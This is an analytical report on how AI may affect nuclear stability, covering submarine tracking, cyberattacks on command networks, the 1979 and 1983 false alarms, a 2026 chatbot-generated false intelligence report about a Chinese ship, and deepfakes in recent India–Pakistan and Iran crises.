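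The assessments by Stefanick and Sanchez are more detailed and deserve more weight, but both depend on how fast research moves. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol. The paper offers this as an illustration and says that nobody can yet measure how much AI accelerates such research. Navies would still have to build the sensors, test them at sea and deploy them, and the other side would probably notice.

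A temporary advantage in tracking submarines is easier to imagine than a permanent end to their ability to hide. Winter-Levy describes a period between the 1960s and the 1980s when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Even then, the Navy could not have carried out a disarming strike.

### Attacks on command networks

An attacker who could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks, because better tracking does not help against a bunker 700 metres underground. A cyberattack might only need to delay retaliation while other weapons destroyed the launchers.

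The people who run a network can be easier to reach than its computers. An attacker could deceive, pressure or locate them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could help enemies find Americans "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI could infer secrets, such as what ministers said in private, from unprotected information.

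The AI models of 2026 made the threat to software more concrete. Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but argues that one could use such discoveries to confuse or delay a warning system or make its operators doubt it. Pimpale infers this from what Mythos can do to ordinary software and gives no example of an AI breaching a nuclear network.

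Defenders can use the same AI skill to find and repair flaws in their own networks before attackers exploit them. Winter-Levy expects states to strengthen their defences in this way, but thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. However, more secure software cannot stop an officer from believing a false message.

Defenders of nuclear networks have some lasting advantages. They own the code and can test repairs on the real system. An attacker has to practise on a replica, because a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war, and the replica is only as accurate as the information from the attacker's spies. The attacker also has to stay hidden inside the network until the day of the strike. But a military that is slow to install repairs could remain exposed to flaws that a new AI model finds in a day.

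A cyberattack that prevented all retaliation therefore seems unlikely. Britain has prepared even for the loss of its government. Its submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter serves a similar purpose.

A more likely danger is that a government discovers an intruder in its command network during a crisis and cannot quickly tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing a first strike. Geist and Lohn add that an attacker might start a war because it wrongly believed it could fool the other side's warning software. They say a defender could also gain confidence if it knew how to fool the software used to find its launchers.

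### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

An attack can weaken a country's nuclear forces even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. Lin considers a nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional one than to begin with a surprise attack. Lin gives the example of an AI that attacks satellites serving both conventional and nuclear forces. A human commander might know about the satellites' nuclear role and hesitate. Programmers could give the AI a list of satellites to spare, but they would have to know what each one does, and its owner has reason to keep that secret.

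A state's response to an attack on its satellites could depend on how many it had left. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations in low orbit to replace the few satellites that now handle early warning and strategic communications from high orbit. Losing a handful out of several hundred would be much less alarming than losing one out of five. But similar constellations would also help to find missile launchers, which would give their owner's rivals a new reason to attack them. Lalwani notes that a state could use anti-satellite weapons in a crisis to create gaps in surveillance so that its launchers could move undetected. It might see this as purely defensive, while the side that lost the satellites might fear that an attack was coming.

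Conventional submarine warfare has a similar problem. American attack submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines would enter the waters where China's missile submarines hide. Stefanick cites a proposal that the United States limit such operations, even if that somewhat weakened its conventional campaign. If underwater drones took over the hunt, their designers would have to decide before the war whether to limit it in the same way.

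### What frightened governments might do

Tracking software can be dangerous even if it does not work, as Lin argued about submarines. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops disagreed about whether AI could ever find a country's launchers, and Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz distinguishes technical progress from beliefs about it and argues that both affect the risks governments take.

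A country may have to guard against an AI system that its adversary does not fully trust. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty. Chinese leaders could not rely on a president's skepticism, because they would lose most of their weapons if they were wrong. They could protect themselves in several ways, but each would be dangerous in its own way.

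| Response | How it protects the weapons | How it could lead to war |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | Leaders may act on a false alarm |
| Dispersal | Trucks and submarines leave known bases | The rival may see preparations for an attack |
| Delegated authority | Officers can retaliate if their leaders are dead or cut off | More people could launch by mistake or without permission |
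| A larger arsenal | More weapons survive | The rival may build more as well |

Russia's choices show that the fear can affect policy. Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that Moscow had once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Worries about American tracking and precision weapons then seem to have led it to invest in a new silo missile, the Sarmat, and to plan on launching during an attack rather than after it. Yet *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts still do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon. The study notes that Russia could launch the Burevestnik early to keep it safe, much as it would disperse its missile trucks and submarines, and that other countries could mistake either step for preparation to attack.

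The same fear motivates some proposals for automation. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how such measures could reinforce one another. As states move towards hair-trigger alert, they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously, and those signs can include a rival's precautions.

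A government that is falling behind in AI could also attack the source of the threat. Pimpale's list of options runs from disrupting the rival's supply chain to bombing its data centres, and the bombing would probably start a war. Pruet and colleagues argue that the temptation to attack depends on how suddenly AI gives the rival an advantage. If the advantage grows slowly, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting. If the weaker side expects to be helpless within a year, it has more reason to attack first.

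Governments can instead protect a second strike with decoys, quieter submarines and spare communication links, none of which require anyone to decide faster. This is a good reason to doubt that AI tracking must lead to hair-trigger alert, though a government in a crisis can change its launch orders much sooner than it can build a submarine.

### More weapons on both sides

The most obvious response to better tracking is to build more weapons, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) explains. If the country in the earlier example doubled its force to 200 launchers, an attacker that could destroy 90% of them would leave 20 launchers instead of ten. The attacker would also need 300 more warheads, at three per launcher. The same logic applies to silos. China is building hundreds of them, and Acton and Panda report that many American officials and analysts want a larger arsenal in response,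 partly so the United States could fight China and Russia at once. New START has expired, so no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals.

Acton and Panda describe a rival school, mostly outside the US government, which considers this effort futile. Its members believe that the United States could not meaningfully limit the damage from a nuclear war with Russia or China, because either country can always take steps to keep enough weapons safe. On this view, if the United States added warheads, Russia and China would add more of their own, and no one would be safer. Acton and Panda do not try to settle the debate, since there has been no nuclear war to test it.

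Others question whether a larger arsenal makes war more likely. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* notes that theorists who think peace depends on mutual vulnerability could consider a weapon stabilising if it preserves Russia's ability to retaliate. By the same reasoning, China's new launchers would calm its leaders and reduce the pressure to fire early. This is plausible for weapons that are hard to destroy, but less so for large silo missiles with several warheads each, which threaten the other side's forces and are themselves tempting targets.

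It is also uncertain how much AI contributes to the build-up, because it adds to an existing rivalry and nobody has shown how many of the new weapons would exist without it. Geist and Lohn point out that missile defence caused similar trouble even when it did not work, and missile defence still gives Russia and China a reason to build more missiles.

Arms control may be easier here than in command systems, because tracking and attack require equipment that other countries can see. Participants in the RAND workshops doubted that states could control AI itself but thought they might monitor the sensors it depends on. Geist and Lohn also suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to refuse such limits, because only its rival would gain from them. But the leader would also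 gain if the limits meant its rival no longer felt it had to launch on warning.

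## Recorded false alarms and a false intelligence report

A government that plans to launch on warning has to trust its warning system, and such systems have reported attacks that were not happening. American computers gave a false warning in November 1979, and Soviet satellites gave one in September 1983. Neither system used modern AI, but both cases show which checks an early-warning system would have to keep if it used AI. In the spring of 2026, a language model contributed to a false report about a Chinese ship, and American forces prepared to act on the report.

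### The training tape of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The attack looked convincing because it came from a training exercise. Someone had loaded the exercise tape into a computer handling live warnings, a mistake Lin calls inexplicable.

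Officers treated the warning as possibly real and held a conference to assess the threat. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations. None had detected a missile, and the alert ended after about six minutes. The military later built a separate site for such tests to keep them off the live computers.

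Lin claims that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, but that depends on where the AI got its data. The tape entered the system at the central computer, after the sensors. An AI that read only that computer's output would have received complete and consistent data showing an attack, and further analysis of that data would not have exposed the error. An AI that was also connected directly to every station would have received conflicting data, because the central computer showed an attack while the stations detected none. Even a simple rule-based program could have reported that conflict.

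So "almost certainly" is too strong for some designs. The officers in 1979 only had to check the sensors directly, whereas Lin's argument requires that they needed information from beyond the sensors. Lin would be right if an exercise or a hacker put false data into the system at the sensor stations themselves. The only clues would then lie outside the warning system, such as the lack of a political crisis that could explain an attack.

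Lin's deeper worry is that the AI would give leaders false confidence. Even the better design could do this if it reports only a conclusion. Software that merges hundreds of feeds into one assessment may hide disagreements among them that the officers needed to know about.

### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite signaled that the United States had launched a missile. Four more alerts followed within minutes, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

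Petrov had little to check the warning against. Operators watching the satellite's images could not see a missile's plume. Ground radars could not yet detect missiles from America, which would take many more minutes to rise above their horizon. Petrov also did not fully trust the satellite system, because he knew it was new. Above all, an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, because he had learned to expect a massive American first strike. A small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He reported a false alarm, and the radars never detected anything.

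Investigators later concluded that the satellite's software had mistaken sunlight, reflected off high clouds at a particular angle, for rocket exhaust. Engineers then had the system compare its readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which would not detect the same reflection.

Most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his reasons may have been less clear that night than he later made them sound. He also said he was never sure the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even. The decision to retaliate was not his, and if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar evidence. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, when relations with Washington were very bad and an attack seemed more plausible than usual.

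Nobody in 1983 knew to train software to ignore such reflections. Petrov made up for this by considering what an enemy would want to achieve, which was not in the satellite data.

Petrov's rule was a good guess about one enemy at one time, but it would be dangerous to copy into software. An attack today might well begin with a few missiles, from a smaller nuclear power or against a capital city, and a program that dismissed every small attack would miss it.

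### Why an accurate sensor can still be wrong most of the time

Simple arithmetic shows why officers in both cases were right to doubt an apparently reliable system. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. In 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

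In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because attacks are so rare, the result depends mainly on *f*. The table applies the same reasoning to better software and to adding a second, equally good sensor, in which case an alarm counts only if both sensors raise it.

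| Illustrative warning system | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two sensors whose errors are independent | 91% |
| Two sensors, where 1% of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 49% |
| Two sensors, where 10% of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9% |
| Two sensors that read the same false input | 1% |

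Even if software eliminated nine in ten false alarms, more than 90% of the remaining alarms would still be false. Adding a second sensor helps far more, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's errors, nearly all of that benefit is lost.

Sunlight reflected off clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a radar, which supports the American practice of wanting confirmation from both. An AI that processed both data streams could undo this advantage even if the sensors stayed the same, since a single fault in the AI, or a single tape of a simulated attack, could corrupt both readings. Two separate AI models might also share a weakness if they were trained on the same simulated attacks.

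The other important number is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If officers have good reason to put that chance at 1 in 1,000, because a war has begun or a rival has threatened to strike, an alarm from the same single sensor is real about half the time. Even at the 91% for two independent sensors, a president who always retaliated on a double alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

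### The report about the Chinese ship

Estimates of the chance of an attack rely on intelligence about the rival, and analysts now use language models to produce some of it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September that one such report had falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was produced that spring, during the American war with Iran.

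Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives one of the fullest summaries of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

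The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four anonymous sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials re-examined the report, found that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, and called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with the discovery, but the other summaries credit officials. Nobody has explained what prompted the second look. It matters whether a required review caught the error or one person happened to be suspicious, because only the review would be likely to catch the next one.

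### What remains unconfirmed

The American government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a Pentagon official declines to discuss particular intelligence reports or alleged plans, and says the department remains committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence. On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news, but did not mention this article. Beijing had not commented by then.

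Newspapers on several continents carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage is not additional evidence. CNN's four sources are better evidence than one, but readers cannot tell whether all four had seen the report themselves or some had heard about it from the others.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told the network that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is also unknown.

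It is hard to say what kind of mistake this was without knowing what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, a plausible falsehood made up by a language model. But many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and if the ship was carrying some of those, the chatbot may instead have misjudged real evidence, as a human analyst might have done. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which makes a hallucination more likely but doesn't prove it.

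### How near it came to war

The same source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. The boarding did not take place, so both statements are judgements about what might have followed if it had.

The military seems to have come close to boarding the ship. For a war to follow, China would have had to respond with force rather than a protest, the United States would have had to strike back, and both governments would have had to fail to find a way to stop. None of the published accounts mentions a change in the readiness of either country's nuclear forces.

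Earlier cases suggest that a boarding need not lead to fighting. Faucon and Seligman (2025) reported in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* that American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods bound from China to Iran that had uses in conventional weapons. The cargo was later destroyed. No war with China followed. In 1993 the United States wrongly claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. China was furious, but the dispute remained diplomatic.

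Conditions in 2026 were worse than in either case. American forces were already fighting in the region, and China would have found an armed raid on one of its ships harder to overlook than an inspection in port. The Maritime Executive gives the most sensible assessment, which is that the boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and, in the wrong circumstances, could have led to a wider conflict. Officials stopped the raid before anything happened at sea, so the mistake only wasted some effort. It came close to causing an unlawful or at least indefensible raid, but was still a long way from causing nuclear war.

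The *Yinhe* case also shows that, even without AI, intelligence agencies can be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo. In 2026, AI reduced the work needed to turn a wrong answer into an official document. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence. Readers usually take such a format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources, but here it showed only that someone had asked for that format.

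### From an ordinary report to a nuclear warning

Shanahan had described this kind of failure in September 2025. He argued that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, because it did so in an intelligence office or a conventional unit far from NC3. He considered language models arguably a more immediate risk than people assumed, because text written for another purpose can end up in nuclear planning with no mention of its source.

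The ship report travelled only part of that route. It reached commanders who could order a raid, but there is no sign that it reached anyone responsible for nuclear warning. If it had, it could have made a satellite alarm seem more likely to be real, and a deliberately faked report could do the same. Suppose warning officers had heard that China was secretly shipping nuclear components into a war zone and had raised their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A single satellite alarm would then have seemed about 50% likely to be real instead of 1%.

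Such a change would be hard to undo once forces had acted on the report. A raid would have made relations with China more dangerous, whatever the ship was carrying, so officers would have been partly right to worry more. The resulting crisis would then have made the false report believable, even though the report had helped to cause it.

Because a cargo ship is slow, officials had time to re-examine the report while the aircraft were in the air. A president with seven minutes to deliberate would not have time to find out which paragraph of a briefing came from a chatbot. Shanahan makes the same point about crises in general, and therefore wants leaders to study these influences beforehand, including those from conventional systems.

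Shanahan's most specific proposal would require American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a disclosure on the ship report might have prompted the closer look before anyone launched an aircraft. But Shanahan's rule would not have covered the report, which had nothing to do with nuclear options when the analyst wrote it. The rule would have to cover intelligence reports in general to catch such a case.

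Labels could also lose their effect if nearly every report carried one. The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Schuler reports that there is no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Chinese scholar, Shen Yi, who warns of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing American mistakes, but many American specialists would agree with Shen's warning.

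A more useful rule might require a citation to the original evidence for each important claim, and require a second person to read that evidence before anyone acts. Comparing the ship report with the manifest would have worked for the same reason that contacting the radar stations worked in 1979: both checks bypass the machine that made the error. Asking a second chatbot to review the report would be a weaker safeguard, particularly if it drew on the same databases.

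### How much three incidents can tell

People caught the error in all three cases, but this is weak evidence that such checks are reliable. Even if the cases were independent and a fair sample of all such errors, three successes out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a check that failed as often as 63% of the time. A hundred successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

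The recorded cases are also a biased sample. If a false alarm had led to a large nuclear war in 1979 or 1983, hardly anyone would have been left to record it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because most errors that people catch quickly never become public. The Soviet alarm remained secret for years, and the ship report came to light only because four people spoke to journalists. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but it is unclear how many.

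No one can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted intelligence from one bad report without knowing how many good ones analysts produced the same way. To measure the danger AI adds, researchers would need to compare that rate with the rate for analysts working without it. The armed forces could collect both figures but have not published them.

The incidents are much better evidence that certain failures can happen at all. An exercise appeared as a real attack on live American screens, and a satellite registered sunlight as missiles. If CNN's sources are right, the ship report shows that a language model's mistake can get past a military staff and cause armed forces to move even when people make every decision. That gives the pathway through bad information a case from a real conflict, which flash war and the tracking of submarines still lack.

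This record does not show that the other pathways are less dangerous, because common failures will appear in it before rarer ones, even if the rarer ones would do far more harm. Thousands of analysts can make an error with a chatbot on any working day, whereas a flash war would require automated forces that few countries have connected.

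## Misinformation and deepfakes in past crises

The report about the Chinese ship wasn't meant to deceive anyone, but people also spread falsehoods on purpose, and AI has made this much easier. A deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI to seem real. Fakes could make nuclear war more likely by deceiving a leader, stirring up the public until leaders dare not back down, or making people doubt true messages. Ministers in nuclear-armed states have fallen for false stories, and one answered with a nuclear threat. But studies of the most recent crises have not found a case in which a fake changed a decision to use force.

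### Deceiving a leader

In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to an invented story from a website called AWDNews. The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel* (2016) quotes the headline, in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops into Syria. Asif wrote that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The next day Israel's defence ministry answered that the reported threat "was never said", according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*. The ministry also described the supposed speaker as a former defence minister, so Asif could have spotted the fake by checking who held the job.

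The exchange ended with that correction, but it shows that a senior official can make a nuclear threat in public before anyone has checked the story that prompted it. The incident did not require AI, and Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis with each other. A tweet is also far from a launch order, particularly in Pakistan, where a collective body controls nuclear weapons.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher 2025, in *Foreign Affairs*) argues that a fake could now do much more harm. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. Officials checking a missile warning may look at foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media as well as secret intelligence. A convincing video could lead them to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on American allies. It could also reach President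 Trump directly, because he sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them.

In both examples, the fake works only because something real is happening at the same time. This limits the danger, though a forger could wait for a test or exercise that a government had announced. Dumbacher's real cases are weaker evidence. A deepfake in 2022 showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and another in 2023 led people to believe that President Putin had declared a full mobilisation. Dumbacher does not report that either one fooled a government.

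Officials have repeated fakes. In May 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force "the Undisputed King of the Skies". The newspaper never published the article, as Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirmed. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found jumbled text and a misspelt web address, which suggest that AI generated the page. The page was dated the day of that month's ceasefire with India, so Dar's speech came too late to affect the fighting.

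Singer writes in AI Frontiers that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers. The article's examples are American and Pakistani leaders who reacted to AI images and shared them. These incidents were embarrassing but did not involve military orders. Impostors have also approached officials privately. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his foreign counterparts.

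In late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes into realistic war scenarios at a NATO experiment, and even experienced military planners were susceptible to them, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026). The company sells deepfake detection, and the article gives no figures for how many planners believed the fakes or how much their plans changed.

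### Stirring up the public

The best-documented case is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the fighting. False claims came from both countries and drew on a wide range of material.

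| False claim | Material | Who spread it, or how many saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes left Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million views |
| Pakistani jets fell over the Indian town of Bhuj | Flight simulator | 2.2 million views |
| Pakistan's army spokesman admitted losing two fighters | AI video | A journalist and a news channel, among others |
| India's navy attacked Karachi | Photograph of a 2023 naval drill | Several news outlets and an Indian government minister |
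| Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup | Doctored news tickers and clips | National news channels |
| Indian troops raised a white flag | Text only | Many near-identical posts |

An expert quoted by RNZ (2025) called the video of the army spokesman one of the most convincing deepfakes she had seen. It appeared in debates on mainstream news programmes before anyone debunked it. But the most common misinformation on both sides was old or unrelated footage, so most of the problem would have existed without AI.

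Some people spread falsehoods knowingly. One Indian account urged its more than 460,000 followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". Only 73 of the 437 X posts that Khan and colleagues examined carried a Community Note, which adds context to a post. Several television channels described a teacher killed by shelling as a terrorist. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) reports that his family has sued for 50 million rupees and that a judge rejected the idea that the coverage was a "mere journalistic lapse".

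It is much harder to show that any of this affected the fighting. Khan and colleagues write that online disinformation fed into the escalation, but their evidence is posts and view counts, which don't show what people believed or how governments responded. Joyojeet Pal, a scholar of social media and politics quoted by Hindi (2025), more cautiously said that the misinformation "had the power to push two nuclear armed countries closer to war".

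The timing is evidence against fakes having had a large effect on India's first strikes. The surge of fakes that Khan and colleagues studied began on 7 May, after India had struck. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that most observers expected India to respond militarily after Pahalgam, as it had after attacks in 2016 and 2019, and debated only the form and scale. The Stimson Center also found that both governments tried to calibrate their next actions and made fewer open nuclear signals than in many of their earlier crises.

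*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and military personnel from the two countries, similarly concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate, and that misinformation could have accelerated inadvertent escalation but none occurred. These interviews are better evidence about decisions than view counts are. However, former officials may not know what the people in charge were thinking, and few governments would admit that a false video had influenced them.

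Leaders did face public pressure. McClafferty's interviewees said that local elections in India gave politicians a reason to look decisive, and warned that leaders who make public threats might be unable to retreat without seeming weak. Fakes could add to that pressure by depicting an atrocity that never happened. But many of the fakes in 2025 showed invented victories, which might have made it easier to stop, since both governments ended the fighting by telling their citizens that they had won. McClafferty found no evidence that such stories decided the outcome, but warns that they may encourage both sides to take bigger risks next time.

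The war with Iran in 2026 produced the same kind of material. Soon after the first American strikes, videos appeared online that supposedly showed the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* under attack. One X user claimed that missiles had sunk it, and another that it was on fire. US Central Command replied, "The Lincoln was not hit." A pro-China account shared a fake picture of an American refuelling aircraft supposedly shot down, and millions of people watched a video game clip of an Israeli F-35 being destroyed. Researchers at Clemson University linked at least 62 accounts to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and those on X alone had published 59,403 original posts.

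GovConWire does not report any American military decision that resulted from these fakes. The carrier videos were a poor way to deceive Washington, because the navy could contact the ship. They could have angered Americans into demanding revenge, but there is no sign that enough of them did to constrain the president. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would react to a false report that one had sunk the other's carrier.

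### Doubting what is true

The greatest risk of inadvertent escalation in May 2025 came from a real attack, India's strike on the Nur Khan airbase early on 10 May. The base is close to the headquarters of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could still have seen it as a sign that India was able to destroy its nuclear command. Pakistan's leaders knew that the explosion was real, and they needed a believable account of India's intentions.

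Pakistan's own signals were confusing too. Reuters reported that morning, citing the military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the nuclear command body. A few hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had believed the story about Israel in 2016, denied it. Both statements were genuine, but after three days of fabricated reports of coups and surrenders, a forged version of either would have looked plausible.

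Neog, who directs a security research institute in New Delhi, describes this uncertainty in *A Live-Streamed Crisis*. Neog kept asking what was real, and noticed that respected colleagues had gone unusually quiet. Deepfakes showed Indian leaders apologising to Pakistan, and such material spread while officials took the time they needed to authenticate or deny it. This can confuse signalling between governments. Yet Neog found no evidence that the governments had lost control of information during the crisis, so this danger, too, has not been shown to affect a decision.

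In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned more broadly that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He feared that this would make it harder for the United States to unite people behind deterring or resisting an attack. His own staff had made joke deepfakes so good that an outsider probably could not have recognised them as fake. An unnamed counterintelligence official predicted that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect".

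Bradley's argument fits nuclear crises well, though he was not discussing nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing threats and promises of restraint rather than dismissing them as fakes. He offered no case in which lost confidence had already spoiled a decision, and he also credited AI with faster and better intelligence, including in the rescue of an American pilot that April.

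Doubt also helps people deny things that are true. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls this the "liar's dividend" and cites Donald Trump's baseless claim that pictures of large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. Researchers in Ireland found that people had dismissed real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes. A government caught moving missiles could try the same excuse, though it would probably work better on the public than on a rival with its own satellites.

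Doubt can also be useful. Asif would have done better to be more skeptical, and an official who distrusts every video may wait for confirmation instead of reacting. Doubt becomes dangerous mainly when waiting looks riskier than acting, for instance when a government fears that a first strike will destroy its weapons.

### Asking the other side

A government can easily check a false claim about its own forces, but it has much more trouble checking one about what a rival has said or intends. The best check is often to ask the rival. India and Pakistan have a hotline between the officers who direct their military operations, and they used it on 10 May 2025 to agree on the ceasefire.

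The hotline took several hours to produce a ceasefire. By McClafferty's chronology, the Pakistani officer tried to call at about 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his counterpart was reportedly in a meeting. Rubio then told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was willing to stop. According to an Indian newspaper, the minister answered that the proposal had to come through the hotline. The two officers spoke at about 1:15 p.m. and settled the ceasefire at 3:30.

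India may have insisted on the hotline partly to avoid appearing to accept American mediation, but the rule also meant that an offer counted only if it arrived on a particular line. This was useful in a week when fake videos showed each side surrendering to the other. A dedicated line also gives some protection against cloned voices. Rubio's imitator could contact officials because ministers accept calls and messages from many places, but an impostor would have to break into a dedicated line before using it.

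A hotline confirms who is speaking but not whether the speaker is honest. India says it used the line on 7 May to offer to stop if Pakistan did not escalate, but the fighting continued for three more days. In some earlier crises, the two sides stopped using the line because each feared the other would use it to deceive. The officers who speak on it also cannot agree to anything their political leaders have not approved.

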